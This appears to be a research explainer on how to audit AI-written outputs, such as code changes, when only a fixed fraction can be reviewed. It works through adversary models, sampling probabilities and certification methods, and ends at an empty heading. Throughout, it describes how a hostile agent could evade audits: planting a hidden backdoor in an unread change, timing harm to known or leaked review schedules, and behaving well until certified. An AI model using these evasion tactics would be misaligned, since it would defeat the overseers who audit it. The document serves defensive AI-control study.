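# Worst-case guarantees for auditing untrusted AI outputs on a fixed budget

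## What problem does an auditor with a fixed budget face?

Organisations that hand work to AI systems often cannot check everything those systems produce. For example, an AI agent at a software company might write 1,000 code changes a week when staff have time to read only 50. If the agent only makes honest mistakes, almost any sensible sample of 50 gives a fair picture of its work. Choosing the sample is harder if the agent would slip in something harmful, such as a hidden way into the company's servers, and would rather do it in a change that nobody reads. Such an agent can exploit any pattern in how the company chooses.

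AI control is the study of safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system works against the people overseeing it. One of its questions is how well any method of picking outputs to audit can do in the harder case. People working on computer memory, arms treaties and hospital records had already developed most of the mathematics. They looked for worst-case guarantees, statements that stay true whatever the other side does, within stated limits on what it can see.

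Human reviewers are already in short supply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company where the share of pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular code repositories had no recorded human involvement, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting.

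*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that review of agent-written changes in public repositories is less consistent than review of human-written ones, but improving. In projects that let some changes through unread, 69% of the agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that the projects focus review on the changes they consider riskier. That is sensible for catching honest mistakes, but a hostile agent could exploit it by hiding harm in a test change, provided that a test change can carry the harm.

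### The model

The model reduces all this to a sequence. The horizon T is the number of outputs that arrive (1,000 in the example), the budget B is the number the auditor can inspect (50), and B/T is the audit rate (5%). Each output goes through the same steps:

1. The audited party, here the AI agent, submits an output. It may be a violation, meaning an output that the auditor would reject after a proper inspection. The auditor may also have a suspicion score, a number computed beforehand to indicate how likely or how serious a violation is. In the simplest version there is no score and all outputs look alike.
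2. The auditor decides at once whether to inspect, perhaps by a random draw, and cannot come back to the output later.
3. An inspection uses up one unit of budget. When the budget is gone, everything else passes.
4. The auditor learns the truth about an inspected output and learns nothing about the rest.

A budget of exactly 50 differs from a budget of 50 on average. If the staff tossed a weighted coin for every change, reading each with probability 5%, then in roughly one week in fifteen they would have to read more than 60 changes, and they do not have the hours for that. Until human reviewers come in later, the model assumes that inspecting a change always reveals any violation in it.

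The auditor also does not know whether the outputs it left unread contained violations. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studies an inspector with a few inspections to spread over many periods. The usual way to solve such a game, one stage at a time, assumes that the inspector learns after each period whether a violation happened, and von Stengel calls it "rather questionable" how the inspector would know. This does not matter in that game, because the inspector's best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) use the example of a hospital checking which staff have opened patients' records, and assume that outsiders such as journalists or the government discover what the auditor missed. It is not safe to assume that either solution applies to AI-written code, where a planted flaw might go unnoticed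 for years.

### Audits before and after the fact

Some audits happen before an output takes effect. A code review can hold a change until somebody approves it, and the approval gate on a coding agent pauses a risky command until a person approves or rejects it. A violation caught at this stage does no damage, but the work is delayed and a reviewer must be available and alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. It argues that the busier gate can be less safe, because routine alarms use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch the dangerous action. The argument rests on modelling rather than a study of people, but it is a good reason to treat the budget B as a real limit that a manager cannot raise just by ordering more reviews.

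An audit afterwards cannot prevent anything, but it lets the auditor choose from the whole week's record instead of deciding on each change as it arrives. The audited party also has to act before knowing what will be checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks on the computations behind AI training and use, stresses this point about attackers. If the staff draw their 50 changes on Friday evening, the agent cannot have learned during the week which ones they would be.

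Inspection games can express the difference through the penalty factor f, which is the violator's loss from a caught violation as a multiple of the gain from an uncaught one. In von Stengel's basic game, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 if a violation goes uncaught, and the inspector receives f if it is caught. When f = 0, the inspector catches the violation in time and nobody gains or loses. A value between −1 and 0 fits an audit that arrives after part of the damage is done, and a positive value means that the violator is penalized.

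### What the adversary can see

Theorists call the audited party the adversary when they assume it is hostile, and every guarantee depends on how much they assume the adversary can see.

An oblivious adversary knows the auditor's method, including its probabilities, but chooses all its violations before seeing any audit. An agent is in this position if no one reads its week of work until Friday evening.

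An adaptive adversary knows which earlier outputs the auditor inspected, but not whether the auditor will inspect the current one. One example is a coding agent that can read the review comments on its previous changes.

A fully informed adversary also knows, before acting, whether the auditor will inspect the current output. An agent could learn this from a published review rota or by counting. If it has seen the staff use up their budget of 50 changes by Thursday, it knows they will read nothing on Friday.

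The vocabulary comes from Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994). *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* distinguishes an oblivious adversary from two adaptive ones, "online" and "offline". Both adaptive adversaries see the algorithm's past answers, but they are scored differently. The online one must serve its own requests as it makes them, while the offline one may serve them optimally at the end. Neither sees the algorithm's current random choice before acting. The fully informed adversary does, so it is stronger than any adversary in the paper, and positive guarantees proved against those adversaries may not hold against it.

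### Four yardsticks

The simplest score for an auditor is the probability of detection, the chance of catching at least one violation.

The competitive ratio compares the auditor with a hypothetical clairvoyant auditor, who has the same budget but knows the whole sequence in advance. It is the harm the clairvoyant auditor catches divided by the harm the real auditor catches on average, for the sequence that makes this ratio largest. A ratio of 1 is perfect. Regret, another measure, is a benchmark's result minus the auditor's.

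In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the game value is the payoff that each side can secure when both play optimally. Suppose two outputs arrive, one of them must be a violation, and the auditor can inspect only one. Each side can do no better than choose an output at random with equal probability, so the value is a detection probability of one half.

These scores can disagree wildly about the same auditor. Suppose that the staff read 50 of the 1,000 changes at random and that all violations do equal harm. Here is how they fare in a week with a single violation and in a week with 200:

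| | 1 violation | 200 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 5% | above 99.99% |
| Violations caught on average | 0.05 | 10 |
| Violations a clairvoyant auditor catches | 1 | 50 |
| Clairvoyant result divided by the auditor's | 20 | 5 |
| Regret against the clairvoyant auditor | 0.95 | 40 |

In the bad week, the staff are almost certain to discover that something is wrong, but 190 violations still get through. The probability of detection doesn't reflect that number, so it is the right measure only if one catch is enough to shut the agent down.

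The competitive ratio doesn't show how many violations even a clairvoyant auditor would miss. If all 1,000 changes were violations, any auditor who read 50 of them would score a perfect 1 while the other 950 went through. Regret doesn't show how good its benchmark is, since an auditor who matches a bad policy has zero regret against it. Much of the literature on learning measures regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is a much weaker benchmark than a clairvoyant auditor. The game value doesn't show how the auditor would do against an opponent whose aims differ from those the modeler wrote into the payoffs.

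The standard competitive ratio has to be changed for auditing. In *Online algorithms*, Albers (2003) defines an algorithm for a cost problem as c-competitive if its cost never exceeds c times the optimal cost plus some constant. An auditor wants to maximize the harm caught, so the ratio must be inverted and the constant dropped. With a budget of 50 and equally harmful violations, a constant of 50 would let an auditor who checked nothing count as competitive.

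### Proving that no auditor can do better

A guarantee for one method doesn't show whether a better method exists. Ruling that out requires proving a limit on all methods, and the basic tool for this is the adversary argument. *Adversary Arguments*, a set of lecture notes by Erickson (2009), explains it with an algorithm that must say whether a row of n bits contains a 1, preferably without reading every bit. An imagined adversary shows the algorithm a 0 each time it looks. If the algorithm stops early, the adversary can make its answer wrong by changing an unread bit to 1 if the answer is no, or leaving every bit at 0 if the answer is yes. In both cases, the row still matches everything the algorithm saw. The argument does not depend on the order in which the algorithm reads the bits or how it decides to stop, so it also covers algorithms that nobody has thought of yet.

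The first limit on auditing comes from applying the argument about bits to code changes. If the staff read 50 of a week's 1,000 changes and find them all clean, they still cannot certify the week as clean, however they chose the 50. A similar argument shows that an adversary can defeat any auditor who follows a fixed rule with no randomness. If all outputs look alike, the adversary can run the rule in advance, see which 50 changes it picks when every reading comes back clean, and put the violation in one of the other 950.

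Drawing lots escapes that trick, because nobody can run the draw in advance. The limits of random methods come from a principle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977. In plain words, the best result that a randomised method can guarantee against its worst input equals the best average result that a fixed rule can reach when inputs come at random from the most awkward mixture. So to prove that no randomised auditor can guarantee more than a certain figure, it is enough to invent one random way of placing violations and check that no fixed rule beats the figure on average. With two outputs and one audit:

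A coin toss decides which of the two outputs is the violation, so every fixed rule catches it at most half the time. Therefore, no randomised rule can guarantee more than a 50% chance of catching it.

For one violation placed at random among 1,000 changes, the same argument gives a ceiling of 5%. The adversary in this example is oblivious, but the ceiling also holds against adversaries that see more, because they can ignore the extra information.

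### Which results already exist

Most of what follows draws on three bodies of work. The theory of online algorithms provides the competitive ratio and the adversary models, which come mostly from problems where nobody profits from cheating, such as choosing which pages to keep in a computer's fast memory. Inspection games, which have applications in arms control and tax auditing, provide game values. Audit games, which Blocki and colleagues built on models of guarding targets with limited resources, add punishment and have the auditor commit to a randomised policy by announcing it before the audited party responds.

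As of December 2026, no paper appears to prove a competitive ratio specifically for auditing AI outputs. The gap is narrow, since AI control research includes game-value results and other recent work approaches the problem in several ways.

The closest existing work is probably *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026). In its model, a principal commits to an audit policy, and many agents, who can gain by misreporting, settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. The paper gives efficient algorithms for finding the optimal policy. It also studies a version with a budget that limits the expected number of audits. When that budget is below a threshold, every agent claims the most favourable type, and the best the principal can do is spend the whole budget auditing those claims. This result is for policies that respond to the overall distribution of reports,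 which an auditor who must decide output by output cannot see.

Other papers assume a limited budget but no adversary. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) analyzes which K of T stages of an agent's work a person should review, and models the agent as a Bayesian decision-maker. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proves a regret guarantee for dividing human checks among AI tasks of unknown difficulty. Its method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in synthetic experiments, and up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks.

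*Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a worst-case adversary who gives a learner steps of AI reasoning to accept or reject. But its budget limits how many wrong steps the learner may accept, and unlike an auditor, the learner finds out the right answer after every verdict. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* (2025) considers strategic agents competing for a shared resource, not AI outputs. Its mechanism keeps regret from growing with the horizon, while the expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Those audits come after each allocation and cannot revoke it.

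## What can purely random checks guarantee?

An auditor without a suspicion score can check outputs on a schedule or at random. By the adversary argument, an agent that knows the schedule can avoid it. If the software company's staff read every twentieth change, the agent can make all of the other 950 harmful without the staff catching any. Reading the first ten changes of each day fails in the same way. So does reading the 50 longest, because the agent can keep its harmful changes short.

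Random checks can still fail badly if they follow a pattern. Suppose the staff roll a twenty-sided die to decide where to start, then read every twentieth change from there. They have a 5% chance of reading any given change, so a single violation is equally likely to be caught anywhere. But an agent with 50 violations can space them twenty apart, in changes 1, 21, 41 and so on, and the staff will then miss all 50 of them 95% of the time. If the staff had picked their 50 changes completely at random, they would have missed all 50 violations only about 7% of the time.

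The draw must also stay hidden until the agent can no longer alter its work. If a coding agent can read the script that picks the changes, including the seed of its random-number generator, it can predict which changes will be checked, just as it could with a fixed schedule. *Trusting What You Cannot See* handles this problem for customers who pay a provider to train or run a model. The customer chooses which parts to recompute only after the provider has submitted cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints of its records that would expose any later alteration. Checking is safest when it starts after the whole training run has finished, because earlier checks can reveal where the customer tends to look.

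### One violation

Suppose the staff check 50 of the 1,000 changes, chosen so that every set of 50 is equally likely. Each change then has a B/T = 50/1,000 = 5% chance of being checked, so the staff have a 5% chance of catching the agent's one violation wherever the agent puts it.

This matches the 5% ceiling that came from placing one violation at random, so no method does better when all outputs look alike. A second proof shows more clearly where the ceiling comes from. Under any method, each change has some probability of being read in a week with no violations. These probabilities add up to at most 50, because the staff never read more than 50 changes. At least one of the 1,000 changes therefore has a probability of 5% or lower, and an agent that knows the method puts its violation in that change. If the staff read some changes more often, they have to read others less often, and the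 agent will use those.

Staff who must decide on each change as it arrives can still audit 50 of 1,000 changes with every set of 50 equally likely. They audit each change with a probability equal to the number of audits left divided by the number of changes left, including the current one. For the first change, that is 50/1,000, or 5%. If 30 audits and 400 changes are left, it is 30/400, or 7.5%.

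This only works if the staff know the total number of changes before they draw. If the agent's work might stop at any moment, any change could be the last. To guarantee B/T whenever the work stops, the staff would have to read each of the first 50 changes, and then read each later change t with probability at least 50/t. Over 1,000 changes, that adds up to about 200 audits on average, four times their budget. Auditing afterwards solves this, since the staff can count the changes first.

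### Several violations

Now let the agent hide k violations. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n. The staff could draw C(T, B) different sets of outputs, and C(T−k, B) of those sets avoid every violation. All the sets are equally likely, so the chance that all k violations escape is

C(T−k, B) / C(T, B)

With k = 1 this equals 1 − B/T, as before. For 1,000 changes and 50 audits, the formula gives:

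| Violations hidden | Chance that all escape | Violations caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 35.5% | 1 |
| 50 | 7% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 5 |

*Trusting What You Cannot See* applies the same formula to training records. If an attacker tampers with 100 of a record's 1,000 blocks, ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one tampered block.

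Choosing the 50 changes at random is the best method here too. Suppose the agent places its k violations at random. Until the first catch, the audits reveal nothing that helps the auditor choose which change to read next, and every set of 50 has the same chance of missing all k. No method can therefore guarantee a better chance of at least one catch, and the staff do not need to know k to use random selection.

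Random checks are much weaker against one catastrophic act than against many small ones. The single act goes undetected 95% of the time, and the staff would have to read 950 of the 1,000 changes to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the same harm takes twenty separate acts, 138 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one. An agent that can choose will therefore concentrate its harm in as few outputs as possible. If it hides one violation every week, it has only about a 7% chance of getting through a year without being caught, compared with 95% if it acts only once.

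The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects stores of nuclear material for missing or altered items. As *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains, the agency chooses its sample to have a good chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity" of material. If each item holds only a little, a thief has to tamper with many to get that much, so inspectors can plan for more than one violation. A coding agent may need only one bad change to create a hidden way into the company's servers.

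Engineers who check stored data have found a way to set a minimum size for a harmful loss. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that lets a client sample random blocks of a file to check that an untrusted server still has it. Sampling alone would rarely detect one lost block among millions. Juels and Kaliski, as summarised in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026), added an error-correcting code, which stores redundant data so that the client can rebuild the file when some blocks are missing. The client can then recover from a small loss, and random checks will probably detect a loss too large to repair.

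*LazyLedger* (2019) gives figures for a blockchain, a shared ledger whose users need to know that nobody is withholding data. When the data is encoded into 4,096 shares, a user who randomly samples 15 of them, or 0.4%, gets a 99% guarantee that all the data is available. Because of the encoding, anyone who wants to make even a small piece unrecoverable must withhold about a quarter of the shares, and 15 random samples would all miss that quarter only about 1.3% of the time. Code changes lack this redundancy, so a flaw planted in one of 1,000 changes need not leave any trace in the other 999.

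### Violations as a share of all outputs

Some misconduct only pays if it happens often. Let α be the fraction of outputs that are violations, and let q be the audit accuracy, the probability that an audit of a violation recognises it. One random audit then exposes a violation with probability αq. The chance that N independent audits all miss is (1 − αq)^N, so to bring that chance down to a tolerated level η, the auditor needs

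N = log η / log(1 − αq)

For η = 5%, this is roughly 3 divided by αq, regardless of the horizon. If 10% of an agent's changes are violations and audits are perfect, 29 audits have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the agent writes 1,000 changes or a million. But if the agent commits only one violation, 50 audits have a 5% chance of catching it among 1,000 changes and a 0.5% chance among 10,000. As AI systems produce more, a fixed number of random checks becomes less likely to catch an isolated violation, but remains just as likely to expose an agent that violates the rules at a constant rate.

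In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to companies that sell access to language models. Such a company could save money by secretly running a smaller model than the customer paid for, or running the right model at lower numerical precision. It could also bill for more text than the model produced. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, and only then demands a proof that the promised model produced it. Generating the proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, so the company could not generate one for every request.

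If the company cheats on 10% of requests and an audit of such a request detects the cheating only 1% of the time, about 3,000 random audits reduce the chance of missing all the cheating to 5%, regardless of the total number of requests. That is a negligible number of audits for a company that answers billions of requests a day.

The 1% figure is cautious. In the experiments, the test detected lower precision in 1.3% to 10.3% of requests and a smaller model in 42% to 99%, depending on the model and the type of question. The formula also assumes that an honest company never fails an audit, but a real test can raise false alarms. Guo and colleagues therefore let a company fail up to three of 3,000 daily audits before they reject it. This keeps the chance of rejecting an honest company below about one in ten million each day, but it also lowers the guaranteed chance of exposing a dishonest one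 to about 30% a day. If each day's audits are independent, a company that cheats for a month still has less than one chance in 40,000 of escaping detection.

The result depends on the company cheating on at least 10% of requests. That assumption is reasonable for a company trying to save money, since cheating on a handful of requests would save almost nothing, but not for an adversary that needs to succeed only once. The company must also be unable to tell the auditor's requests from everyone else's. Otherwise it would be a fully informed adversary, able to answer the auditor honestly while cheating its other customers.

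Bodkin and colleagues do the same calculation for audits of people's understanding. In their proposal, independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI company and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff fail, any release that depends on the work has to wait. If 25% of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 10% it takes 44 audits, and at 5% it takes 90. They consider 17 audits a modest budget for three months. That number suits the proposal's main purpose of detecting a general loss of understanding, but 17 audits would probably miss a single change that nobody understands.

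The calculation assumes that failures are independent of each other, but a truly random draw makes that assumption unnecessary. If a quarter of contributions would fail, the draw is equally likely to pick them whether they are scattered across the company or all come from one team. Clustering would matter if the auditors chose a few teams first and then examined several contributions from each. A bigger concern is that the 99% figure holds only if all 17 cases are random, and the proposal lets auditors choose many of their cases by importance or signs of risk.

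### When can the auditor stop?

Clean audits of a random sample cannot prove that there are no violations, but they can show, with a certain confidence, that the violation rate is below a certain level. NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, makes the same point about inspecting shipments for pests. For example, if 10% or more of the agent's outputs were violations, 29 random audits would all come back clean less than 5% of the time.

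That calculation assumes the staff settled on 29 audits in advance. In practice, they would probably look at the results as they came in and stop once the evidence seemed good enough. Each extra look raises the risk that chance results mislead them. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

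Anytime-valid methods avoid this by treating the audits as a series of bets. Suppose the staff want to refute the claim that at least 10% of outputs are violations. They start with an imaginary $1 and bet against the claim. Each clean audit multiplies their money by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each violation multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.90 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.02/0.10) = 1. If the rate is higher, the staff lose money on average.

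Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, implies that if the claim is true, the staff have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. They can therefore stop as soon as they reach $20 and certify with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. This takes 36 audits if all of them are clean, compared with 29 under the fixed plan, and 56 if one audit finds a violation.

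*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses bets like these to decide which of a model's answers an organisation such as a hospital can release. Each answer has a confidence score, and the bets certify how high the score must be for the failure rate among released answers to stay within an agreed limit. The main version checks every answer. Another version checks each answer at random with probability π and gives each check more weight to make up for the unchecked answers. The certificate remains valid, but the upper bound on the expected wait for it grows by a factor of 1/π.

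They tested this on maths problems with a failure limit of 40%, in 20 runs of 2,000 answers at each audit rate. The third column below multiplies the first two:

| Share of answers checked | Answers before first certificate | Approximate checks by then | Runs that breached the limit at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 69 | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 62 | 6 of 20 |
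| 10% | 705 | 71 | 6 of 20 |

The certificate took 60 to 70 checks at every audit rate, and a lower rate spread them over more answers. The average failure rate at the end of the runs was below 40% in every case. The rate sometimes exceeded 40% during the runs, but this does not necessarily contradict the theorem, which allows some excess while few answers have been released. An organisation that had promised never to exceed 40% would still have broken its promise more often with fewer checks. It would also have released only 47% of answers at the lowest audit rate, compared with 93% when it checked everything.

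A certificate is also based on past behaviour. To rely on it for later answers, Khosravi and Huo assume that the failure rate drifts only within set limits. That assumption is plausible for a model that makes honest mistakes, but a hostile agent could behave well until the certificate is issued and then misbehave, so the staff would have to keep auditing.

A pass is harder to certify when the auditor searches for failures instead of choosing cases at random. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results, looking for a type of input that an AI system handles badly. The auditor can end the audit quickly after finding a weakness, sometimes after only 20 cases, but cannot reliably declare a pass before using the whole planned budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no anytime-valid test can declare a deserved pass more often than its permitted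 error rate, because an auditor who is still learning might yet find a weakness.

The reliability of a pass also depends on how well the auditor searches for weaknesses. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed a system that had a serious weakness. Random draws do not depend on the auditor's skill in this way, but they certify only an overall rate, which can hide a weakness in one area. Zhou and colleagues also examined an AI system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category.

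## Does randomness still help when the adversary can react?

The figures for random checks apply to an oblivious agent, but an agent that gets review comments during the week can plan Thursday's changes around Wednesday's audits. In most of the theory of online algorithms, randomness helps much less against an adversary that can react this way. Auditing is an exception, because the auditor has to decide whether to check an output before knowing whether it is a violation.

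### Two theorems about adversaries that react

Ben-David and colleagues study request-answer games, in which an adversary makes requests one at a time, an algorithm answers each before seeing the next, and a cost function assigns a number to the whole sequence. In paging, for example, a computer's fast memory holds K pages, and when a program requests a page that is not there, the algorithm must choose which page to remove. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomised algorithm can keep its cost within a factor of about ln K of the optimum, while no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a factor better than K. For K = 100, these factors are about 5.2 and 100.

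Randomness does not improve the guarantee against an adaptive offline adversary, which serves its own requests only at the end. If a randomised algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor α of that adversary's, so can some deterministic algorithm. The proof treats the problem as a game between a requester and an answerer. A position is lost if the requester can force the cost above α times the optimum from there, whatever the answerer does.

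1. Suppose the opening position is lost. The requester then has a plan that beats every deterministic algorithm. A randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so the plan beats it on average too. This contradicts the assumption that a good randomised algorithm exists, so the opening position is not lost.
2. In a position that is not lost, every request has at least one answer that leads to another position that is not lost. Otherwise the requester could make that request and win.
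3. An algorithm that always gives such an answer never reaches a lost position, and it needs no randomness.

The other theorem combines two guarantees. If algorithm G stays within a factor α of any adaptive online adversary, and algorithm H stays within a factor β of any oblivious one, then G stays within αβ of any adaptive offline adversary. In the proof, the offline adversary serves its own requests with a private copy of H instead of waiting until the end. That makes it an online adversary, so G stays within a factor α of H. The requests do not depend on H's coin tosses, so H stays on average within a factor β of the optimum. Multiplying the factors gives αβ, and by the previous theorem some deterministic algorithm also achieves αβ.

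This bound cannot be improved in general. A paging algorithm that throws out a random page has α = K, and the best β is about ln K. The offline adversary can force a factor of αβ on that algorithm, which is about 519 for K = 100.

Coester and Tudose (2026) show in *Chasing Small Sets Optimally Against Adaptive Adversaries* how much an adversary's ability to react can matter. In their problem, a player has to keep moving to stay inside a changing set of at most k allowed points. The best randomised ratio against an oblivious adversary grows like k². Coester and Tudose found a deterministic algorithm whose ratio grows like 2^k. They also proved that no randomised algorithm can do better than 2^(k−1) against an adaptive online adversary, so randomness improves the ratio by at most a constant factor once the adversary can react.

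### Why the theorems do not cover auditing

The oblivious adversary is the same in auditing as in the theorems. An adaptive adversary in auditing sees past decisions but not the current one, as do both adaptive adversaries in the theorems. If the benchmark is a clairvoyant auditor, the scoring matches the offline version. Despite these similarities, an auditor facing an adaptive agent can lose by giving up random draws, because an agent that knows a fixed rule can avoid every audit.

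The theorems do not apply here because they assume that the algorithm receives each request before answering it. In paging, for example, the request identifies the page the program needs. An auditor can see a code change but not whether it is a violation, and the right answer depends on that.

In the earlier example, two outputs look alike, one is a violation, and the auditor has one audit. The auditor should inspect the first output if it is a violation and save the audit if it is clean. Each case has a right choice, as step 2 of the proof requires, but the auditor has to make the same choice in both because the outputs look alike. An auditor who follows any fixed rule therefore catches nothing against an agent that knows the rule.

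Tossing a coin to choose which output to inspect still catches the violation half the time, even if the agent learns whether the first output was inspected before it submits the second. If the agent has not committed its violation in the first output, it must do so in the second, which the auditor inspects if it did not inspect the first. An agent that was also free to stay honest would do better, because it could submit an honest first output and commit a violation in the second only if the audit had already been used.

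Splitting each output into two requests turns auditing into a request-answer game. The adversary first announces an output, the auditor decides whether to inspect it, and the adversary then declares whether it was a violation. The theorem now applies, so randomness doesn't help. But this adversary is fully informed, because it chooses whether to misbehave after seeing the audit decision. Randomness helps an auditor only if the agent must make that choice before seeing the decision.

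*Computational bounds on randomized algorithms for online bin stretching* (2024) likewise notes that randomised algorithms in general need the input to be independent of the algorithm's decisions. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (2026) imposes a similar condition on an adversary that tests a searcher in an unknown network. Before each of the searcher's moves, the adversary must decide whether the search stops there, without revealing its choice.

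Deterministic methods can sometimes work even when information is hidden. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) studies learners, such as spam filters, that sort items into two categories and learn the correct answer only for items they put in one of them. It shows that if a class of rules can be learned in the easiest standard setting, where the learner always sees the correct answer, then a deterministic learner can also learn it with this limited feedback. An auditor might therefore manage without random draws if the visible features of an output determined whether it was a violation. But these learners have no fixed budget, and they have no rule to learn if an agent can make harmful changes look just like harmless ones.

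### When the agent knows the next decision

No method of choosing audits works against a fully informed agent. The agent submits a clean change when the staff will read it and a harmful one when they will not. With 50 audits for 1,000 changes, at least 950 harmful changes get through and the staff never catch one. A clairvoyant auditor with the same budget would catch 50, so the competitive ratio is infinite. For any budget B smaller than the horizon T, and any way of randomizing the audits, at least T − B violations get through, so the staff would have to read every change to stop the agent.

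A small leak can do as much damage as a large one, because an agent that needs only one harmful change has to learn of only one change that the staff will skip. If the review rota for a single afternoon leaks, the agent can wait until that afternoon to make its harmful change.

This makes the timing of the draw important. The staff could pick 50 numbers between 1 and 1,000 on Monday, or they could draw lots for each change after the agent submits it. Both methods can give every set of 50 changes the same chance, and an oblivious agent would do equally well against either. But an agent that gets into the staff's files on Tuesday can read Monday's list and is fully informed for the rest of the week, whereas it can't read draws the staff haven't made yet.

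Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, call an adversary white-box if it sees everything in the algorithm's memory and every random number drawn so far. It is weaker than a fully informed adversary because it has to choose its next input before the algorithm draws new random numbers. This difference disappears once an auditor has spent its budget.

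### Can the agent make the sample misleading?

The staff may also want to use their audits to estimate properties of the agent's work, such as the share of changes that are violations. An agent that watches the audits might try to distort that estimate. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies this as a game in which an adversary sends a stream of n elements, sees the current sample after each one, and tries to make the final sample unrepresentative.

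One attack targets Bernoulli sampling, which keeps each element independently with a fixed probability. The adversary sends numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5. If the sampler keeps a number, the adversary moves to the upper half of the remaining range, and otherwise it moves to the lower half, so its second number is 0.75 or 0.25. Every new number is larger than all those in the sample and smaller than all those the sampler skipped, so the sample ends up containing exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. If it holds 50 numbers out of 1,000, its median is around the 25th smallest, while the true median is around the 500th.

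The attack requires values that differ by extremely small amounts. Halving the range 1,000 times takes numbers with about 300 decimal places. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also give a version that needs fewer possible values, but for a stream of 1,000 elements their theorem still requires about 10^124. They describe the attack as "theoretical only".

A coding agent could easily hide a 124-digit number in a comment, so the precision alone would not stop it. The staff are safer because they have no reason to ask questions that precise. They might ask what share of changes affects the login system, but not what share carries a hidden number below some 124-digit threshold.

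The number of questions also determines how large the sample must be. Suppose the staff choose M categories in advance and want the sample to show the share of changes in every category to within ε, except with probability δ. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a sample of size

k = 2 (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

is enough for reservoir sampling, a method that keeps a sample of fixed size by sometimes replacing an earlier pick with a new one. The agent may watch the sample throughout. Because M appears inside a logarithm, even a million categories are affordable.

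For a single category, such as violations, an adversary that can react weakens the guarantee only by constant factors. Suppose the staff read each change with probability 5% and count every violation they find as 20. Each time the agent submits a violation, the true count rises by 1, and the staff's estimate also rises by 1 on average. The agent can use what it has seen so far to decide when to submit violations, but this doesn't change the expected gap between the estimate and the true count.

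Such a process is called a martingale, and known inequalities limit how far it is likely to move from its starting value. The usual proof for random samples does not work here because it assumes the agent fixed the number of violations in advance. To cover M categories, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev allow each a failure probability of δ/M, for a total of at most δ.

The staff have to decide what counts as a violation before they look at the sample. If they search it for a striking pattern and then estimate how common that pattern is, every pattern they might have picked counts as a category.

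The table shows how many audits it takes to estimate every share to within 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 99% probability (δ = 0.01). The first column of results uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for samples from a population that does not react. For one category, the bound gives ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) audits. The other two columns allow for an adaptive agent.

| Categories | No reaction (Hoeffding) | Reservoir sampling | Bernoulli sampling, on average |
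|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 4,239 | 23,966 |
| 1,000 | 2,442 | 9,765 | 51,597 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,823 | 15,292 | 79,228 |

With reservoir sampling, protection against an agent that reacts requires at most four times as many audits. The Bernoulli figures look much worse, mostly because the proof sets aside half of the permitted error for variation in the number of audits. If the staff divide their catches by the expected number of audits instead of the actual number, a similar inequality gives about 4,300 audits for one category.

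None of these numbers grows with the length of the stream. A company with a million outputs could estimate its violation rate by auditing 0.4% of them. With only 50 audits, the software company in the example gets a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality that the error is at most 23 percentage points. The bound for reservoir sampling guarantees an error of at most 46 percentage points, which is almost worthless.

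### Samples of a fixed size

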